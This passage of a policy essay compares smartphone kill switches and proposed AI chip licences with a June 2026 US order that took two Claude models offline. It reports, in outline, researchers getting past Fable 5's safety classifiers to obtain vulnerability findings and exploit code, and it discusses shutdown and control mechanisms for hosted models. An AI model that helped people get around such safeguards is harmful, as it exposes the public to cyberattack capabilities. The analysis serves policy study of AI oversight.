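The objection is stronger against the proposed operating licences for AI chips, because these would add a remote control that doesn't exist now. O'Grady warns that attackers could use such a mechanism to disable chips in critical systems, and that older chips might keep their weaknesses after the rules change. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. NVIDIA sells the chips, so it has an interest in avoiding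 restrictions, but its concern about a single point of failure is fair.

Current legislation doesn't require a kill switch in chips, although CyberScoop says the Chip Security Act would. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill explicitly forbids one, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also finds that the draft avoids such a requirement. O'Grady's earlier critique more carefully described a requirement to verify where chips are and a government study of further controls that might include a kill switch.

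### The smartphone kill switch

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. It links an iPhone to its owner's account on Apple's servers. A thief can erase the phone but can't use it again without the owner's password. If the owner gets the phone back, the same password unlocks it.

Many American officials wanted every phone to have something similar. Minnesota passed the first state mandate in May 2014, and California followed in August. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade body, had warned that hackers could use the switch to disable phones belonging to soldiers, police and emergency workers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, feared that police could misuse it too. In 2011 San Francisco's BART railway had cut off mobile service during protests. EFF also argued that a mandate could "lock in" a poor technology and discourage better ones.

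The California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection warned in *SB 962* (2014) that companies would have only seven or eight months to redesign their phones, and would lose access to California's market if they missed the deadline. But 16 companies, including Apple, Google and Samsung, had already signed a voluntary pledge to provide a free kill switch on new phones by the same date, July 2015. The pledge made it harder to argue that the technology was impractical.

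California's law went further than the pledge by requiring each phone to prompt its owner to turn on the lock during setup. The bill's supporters compared this to vaccination, since even people without a lock would benefit if thieves expected most phones to have one. Suppose a stolen phone sells for $300 if unlocked and $50 for parts if locked, and a thief can't tell which phones are locked. If 20% of phones are locked, a stolen phone is worth $250 on average. If 90% are locked, it is worth $75. Owners who consider only their own phone will ignore this benefit to others, which is a good reason for a default setting.

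California Code's *Section 22761* (2017) also addresses several of the objections. The owner can turn off the lock at any time, and a locked phone must still be able to call 911. Government requests to cut off service must follow the state's existing restrictions. Manufacturers can use hardware, software or both, which reduces the risk of tying the industry to one technology. The law exempts older models that companies could not reasonably redesign and protects shops from liability for hacking unless they knowingly sold phones with a flaw that nobody could fix.

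### What happened to thefts

In February 2015, officials in San Francisco, New York and London announced large falls in phone theft.

| City | Smartphones | iPhones |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2013 to 2014 | −27% | −40% |
| New York, 2013 to 2014 | −16% | −25% |
| London, monthly average since September 2013 | About −50% | Not given |

These falls came before either state's mandate took effect, so they are evidence for Apple's voluntary lock, not for the laws. They may also overstate the lock's effect. CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* reports that all robberies and thefts in San Francisco fell by 22% over the same period. If iPhone thefts had only followed that trend, every 100 would have fallen to 78. They fell to 60, which is 23% lower than 78. The lock's effect could be larger than that, because the citywide total includes phone thefts.

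Policing also contributed. The California committee cites a 77% fall in smartphone thefts on San Francisco's transit system after it hired more police officers. The officials who announced the figures had campaigned for kill-switch laws, according to Fortune's *Those kill switches on smartphones are working* (2015).

Some thieves seem to have switched to stealing other phones. In Claims Journal's *iPhone ‘Kill Switch’ Cuts Thefts According to Crime Data* (2014), New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, said crime had surged against people whose phones lacked a kill switch. This makes it more likely that Apple's lock worked, since better policing alone would probably have protected those people too. It also means that some of the crime iPhone owners avoided fell on others instead, which strengthens the case for putting a lock on every phone.

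It is unclear how much the mandates added, because they took effect on the same date as the industry's pledge. The early success also didn't last everywhere. London's police recorded about 80,000 phone thefts in 2024, up from about 64,000 in 2023, even though locks were standard by then. In 2025 the police broke up a gang suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones to China. The switch made stolen phones less valuable, but thieves can still sell a locked phone for parts or trick its owner into removing the lock.

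### How attackers used the phone lock

Attackers have used phone security tools against the phones' owners. In 2012, before Activation Lock existed, hackers tricked Apple's support staff into giving them access to the journalist Mat Honan's account, then remotely erased his phone, tablet and laptop. In May 2014, Australians found their iPhones locked with a message demanding money. The attackers had apparently obtained the owners' passwords elsewhere and used Apple's tool for lost phones.

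More recently, thieves in American bars watched people type their passcodes, stole their phones and changed their account passwords, which locked the owners out. In January 2024 Apple added an optional protection against this. When the phone is away from familiar places, the most sensitive changes require a face or fingerprint scan and a one-hour delay. The delay gives the owner time to react, but it would make an emergency stop for an AI system much less useful.

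These cases show that the industry's fear of hacking was justified on a small scale, but nobody is known to have disabled phones across a whole country. Most attackers needed the owner's password, so each stolen password gave them control of only one person's devices. An AI developer's switch would be a more valuable target because it could affect every customer.

There is no sign that the lock hurt phone sales. Apple sold about 150 million iPhones in the financial year that ended as the lock arrived, 169 million the next year and 231 million the year after. Larger screens explain much of the last increase, so these figures aren't evidence that the lock attracted buyers. The lock did create a new kind of false stop, because second-hand dealers sometimes have to scrap working phones whose previous owners forgot to turn it off.

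### Why people accepted one switch and not the other

AI kill switches fall between the smartphone lock and the Clipper chip. The lock protects the phone's owner, who can turn it off and undo a mistake, while Clipper protected the public from the device's owner and gave control to the government.

| Switch | Who controls it | Whom it mainly protects | Whether a mistake can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
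| Clipper's access field | The government | The public | No; messages stay exposed |
| Phone lock | The phone's owner | The owner and other phone users | Yes, by the owner |
| Switch for a company's own AI agent | The company using the agent | The company and people its agent affects | Access can be restored; some actions can't be reversed |
| Switch for a hosted AI model | The developer, possibly under government orders | Customers and the public | The model can restart; losses from the outage may remain |
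| Operating licence in an AI chip | Whoever issues the licence | The public | The chip can restart if the issuer agrees |

A company that can stop its own agents has much the same reason to accept a kill switch as a phone owner does, because it chooses when to use the switch and benefits directly from it. A switch for a whole model can't give customers the same control, because a customer using the model for an attack would disable it. Someone else must be able to stop the model against that customer's wishes, and honest customers will want protection from mistaken shutdowns.

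California's phone law suggests ways to provide it. Lawmakers could require developers to restore service promptly once the danger has passed, and to verify that a government order is genuine before obeying it. They could also protect essential uses, as the phone law does by keeping 911 calls working. For example, a developer might have to switch hospitals to a safe older model before stopping a faulty one, unless the danger was too urgent.

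## The US government's shutdown of two Claude models in June 2026

Anthropic's customers had no such legal protection in June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department took the company's two newest models offline for almost three weeks. The case is the best evidence so far of how a government's power to stop an AI model affects the people who use it.

### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic let only a small group of trusted partners use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

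On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials that Amazon researchers had obtained restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5. Several tense calls between Anthropic and the government followed. According to *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026), a source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

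The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company disabled both models for everyone that night but kept its other models running.

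On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Some websites had wrongly reported its return on 18 June.

### How serious the flaw was

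Amazon's method led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

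David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that Sacks was mainly concerned that the method got past the barrier between the consumer model and the full hacking ability of Mythos. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the method, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

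Both accounts could be partly right. Amazon's researchers may have obtained nothing that weaker models couldn't provide. But Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5's safeguards were all that kept the public from those abilities. An official could reasonably worry about what the next person might obtain by bypassing them.

Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor, but some outsiders agreed. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to the government that the models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, though the order had treated the safeguards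 as inadequate.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he identified CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. Without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the June order was a false stop.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

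The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets the department set temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter applied the second provision to foreigners from every country, which was unprecedented.

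Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal case plausible but unsettled. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers whether the government might have been controlling the model's weights or some of its answers. The weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would affect foreign employees and hardly any customers. The government could instead argue that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a complete ban only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably catch them.

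The remaining possibility is that any use of the model from abroad is an export. Mayer Brown points out that the department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

The government's best reply may be that enough access to a model could give away much of its technology through distillation, in which someone trains a copy on the model's answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

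Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later without a judge overruling it, and the models returned. Kessler still regards the power as available. He told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the government's voluntary process for reviewing new models.

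### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic said it had to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That was probably the number of people who could use Fable 5 rather than the number who had, since the model was only three days old. The cyber defenders using Mythos 5 lost it for at least two weeks, and those missing from Lutnick's list waited longer. The security experts called this dangerous because they believed Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Their letter offered an informed opinion about the risk but did not count attacks that defenders failed to stop.

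Anthropic may have lost sales because of the shutdown, but its accounts don't show how much. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives revenue of $11.6 billion for April to June, up about 144% on the previous quarter, and $17 billion for July to September, up about 47%. Almost all of the shutdown fell in the earlier, faster quarter, so it would be a mistake to blame it for the slower growth. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* adds that customers could hardly have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days.

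Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that similar government actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that customers left. One forecaster at FutureSearch estimated that lifting the ban raised a pessimistic valuation of the company from about $627 billion to $720 billion, while the middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. This is only one forecast, but in it the shutdown matters mainly as a sign that something worse could happen.

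The episode may also have slowed another developer. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6 (named in Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said such reviews were not sustainable. The request was part of a voluntary process that President Trump had created on 2 June, before the order against Anthropic. But a developer that had just seen a rival lose its best model had a strong reason to volunteer. This is some of the best evidence for the burden argument, because a shutdown authority can delay a release even if the government never uses it again.

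### Foreign customers' trust

European politicians reacted within days. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. The British MP Al Carns said British hospitals had been using Fable 5. The model was three days old, so a trial of it was unlikely to be essential to anyone's care. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too much on American providers.

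Some of the policies they wanted were already under way. Bracy notes that the European Commission had proposed measures to strengthen Europe's own chips, AI and cloud services earlier in June, and that Canada had published a strategy with similar aims the week before. The shutdown gave supporters of these plans a vivid example, but it can't have prompted them.

David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might drift towards models made in their own countries. He also expected the dispute to end within 48 hours, but it lasted more than two weeks. Weiss Ratings cites a precedent from Asia, arguing that American controls on chip-making equipment led the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix to approve Chinese suppliers for their factories in China. Both views are reasonable, but they are opinions about what customers will do and don't show whether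 any switched.

Customers who wanted to leave had alternatives. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code in the week of the ban, and that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights days later. The US government can't switch off downloaded copies of either. But Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July because American models had refused its requests, not because it feared another shutdown.

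### Planning for a model to disappear

Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, told Bracy that companies should plan for AI models becoming unavailable, as they do for other interruptions. In June customers could move to Opus 4.8, but an order covering all of Anthropic's models would have forced them to find another supplier.

A second American supplier protects a customer well against ordinary failures but less well against government orders. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance a year of a long outage, and the outages are independent. The chance that both fail in the same year is then 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Adding a 1% chance of a government order that stops both raises the total to about 1.25%, five times as high. An open-weight model on the customer's own computers would avoid this shared risk but might do the work less well.

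A government official told Axios that other models on the market didn't pose the same risk as Mythos because they were less capable. Future orders may therefore target the strongest models. A company could be safer with an older model as its backup than with a rival's best model, provided it has already tested its work on the older one.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider checking users' nationality. Such checks would have kept Fable 5 running for Americans in June, but they would burden every user and do nothing for the foreign customers whose trust was most at risk.

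### Whether politics played a part

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government when the letter arrived. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a national security risk. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei’s reputation* (Nolan, 2026), a federal court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing.

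This history makes political motives for the June order more believable, as does the reaction of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. But Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, the department lifted the controls in less than three weeks, and the government asked OpenAI to restrict its next model too. Officials trying to ruin Anthropic would probably have kept the controls in place longer.

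Dean Ball, who briefly worked in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or taking an extreme view of national security. This was hard for anyone to judge because the government acted through a private letter that gave few reasons. Such a letter looks much the same whether an official is responding to a real danger or punishing a critic. Either way, the recipient has to obey it before disputing it.

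### What a statute would change

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American AI companies "every time a vulnerability surfaces". Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to its rivals would stop them from releasing new models, because people can find narrow ways around any model's safeguards. That warning probably overstates the danger, since the government was concerned about a bypass on a model with unusual hacking abilities, but more models will have those abilities as rivals catch up.

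Supporters of legislation, by contrast, argue that refusing to pass a law written for AI doesn't keep officials from shutting models down, since they have already done so without one. Rasser, in War on the Rocks, wants Congress to create a review agency with proportionate remedies. Just Security similarly argues that without broader safety rules, the department may be left with private, one-off orders. Even Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a fair and open process based on technical facts.

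The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would supply some of what was missing.

| | June 2026 order | H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for acting | Risk that foreign military intelligence could benefit | An incident that has already occurred |
| Extent | Every foreign person, worldwide | Proportionate to the incident |
| Consultation | No formal review by other departments | Commerce Secretary and Director of National Intelligence |
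| Oversight by Congress | None required by the letter | A report on the order |
| Challenge | Negotiation or a lawsuit | A request for reconsideration, and a petition to an appeals court |
| End date | None; "until further notice" | None |

Under the bill's timetable, Anthropic could have had an answer to its objections by 19 June, though it might have been another refusal.

Graduated measures could bring the greatest benefit. If Sacks's account is right, officials asked for a repair, and when the developer refused, they used the only strong power they thought they had. A law could let them order the repair, or order a developer to send doubtful requests to an older model while the rest of the service continued. After Fable 5 returned, some of its blocked requests already went to Opus 4.8.

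None of this would reduce uncertainty much if officials could still send export-control letters, as they could under H.R. 9917. To prevent that, Congress would have to require emergency orders against hosted models to follow the new procedure.

### Who should decide

Frazier and Lisa Klaassen ask who should decide to use an AI kill switch. In June, one Cabinet secretary effectively made that decision after a warning from Amazon. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, so it had little financial reason to raise a false alarm, but it had no duty to publish its findings. Anthropic was also poorly placed to judge whether to withdraw the model, because doing so would cost it money.

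One solution is to separate the technical judgement from the decision. Independent testers would report how dangerous a flaw was, and an official who answers to the public would then decide what to do. Amodei proposed something close to this days before the letter, when he said the government should be able to block a model that an outside assessment found unacceptably risky. In a fast-moving emergency, the law could let the official act first and require the testers' report within a day or two.

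The testers would need a common scale. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a bypass by how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score very low on the first measure. Companies that sell AI have a reason to set the threshold for action too high, so the government should test any such scale before adopting it.

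### Did new safeguards bring the models back?

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. It also promised government testers earlier access to powerful new models, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for their research. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick said that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). After Anthropic added controls, officials thus allowed what they had been refusing, much as they had reopened the polar rocket route from Florida.

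This supports the enabling argument less than it seems to. Anthropic could already shut down both models on the day it launched them, but this ability didn't reassure the government and only made the order easy to obey. The new classifier is also more like an ordinary brake than an emergency stop, because it checks requests all the time. It blocks more harmless coding requests than before, which may be partly why *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users thought the model had become worse after its return.

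Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. A list of approved users made its return possible, because the government could restore the model to organisations it trusted while keeping it from everyone else. The case is therefore better evidence for precise controls than for a switch that stops everything. However, these controls only restored access that the government had taken away, and without the order Fable 5 would have stayed on sale throughout June.

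Lutnick also kept the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". An official who can withdraw a model again has less reason to block it now, so this power may have helped Mythos 5 return. A hospital abroad could see the same power as a good reason not to depend on the model.
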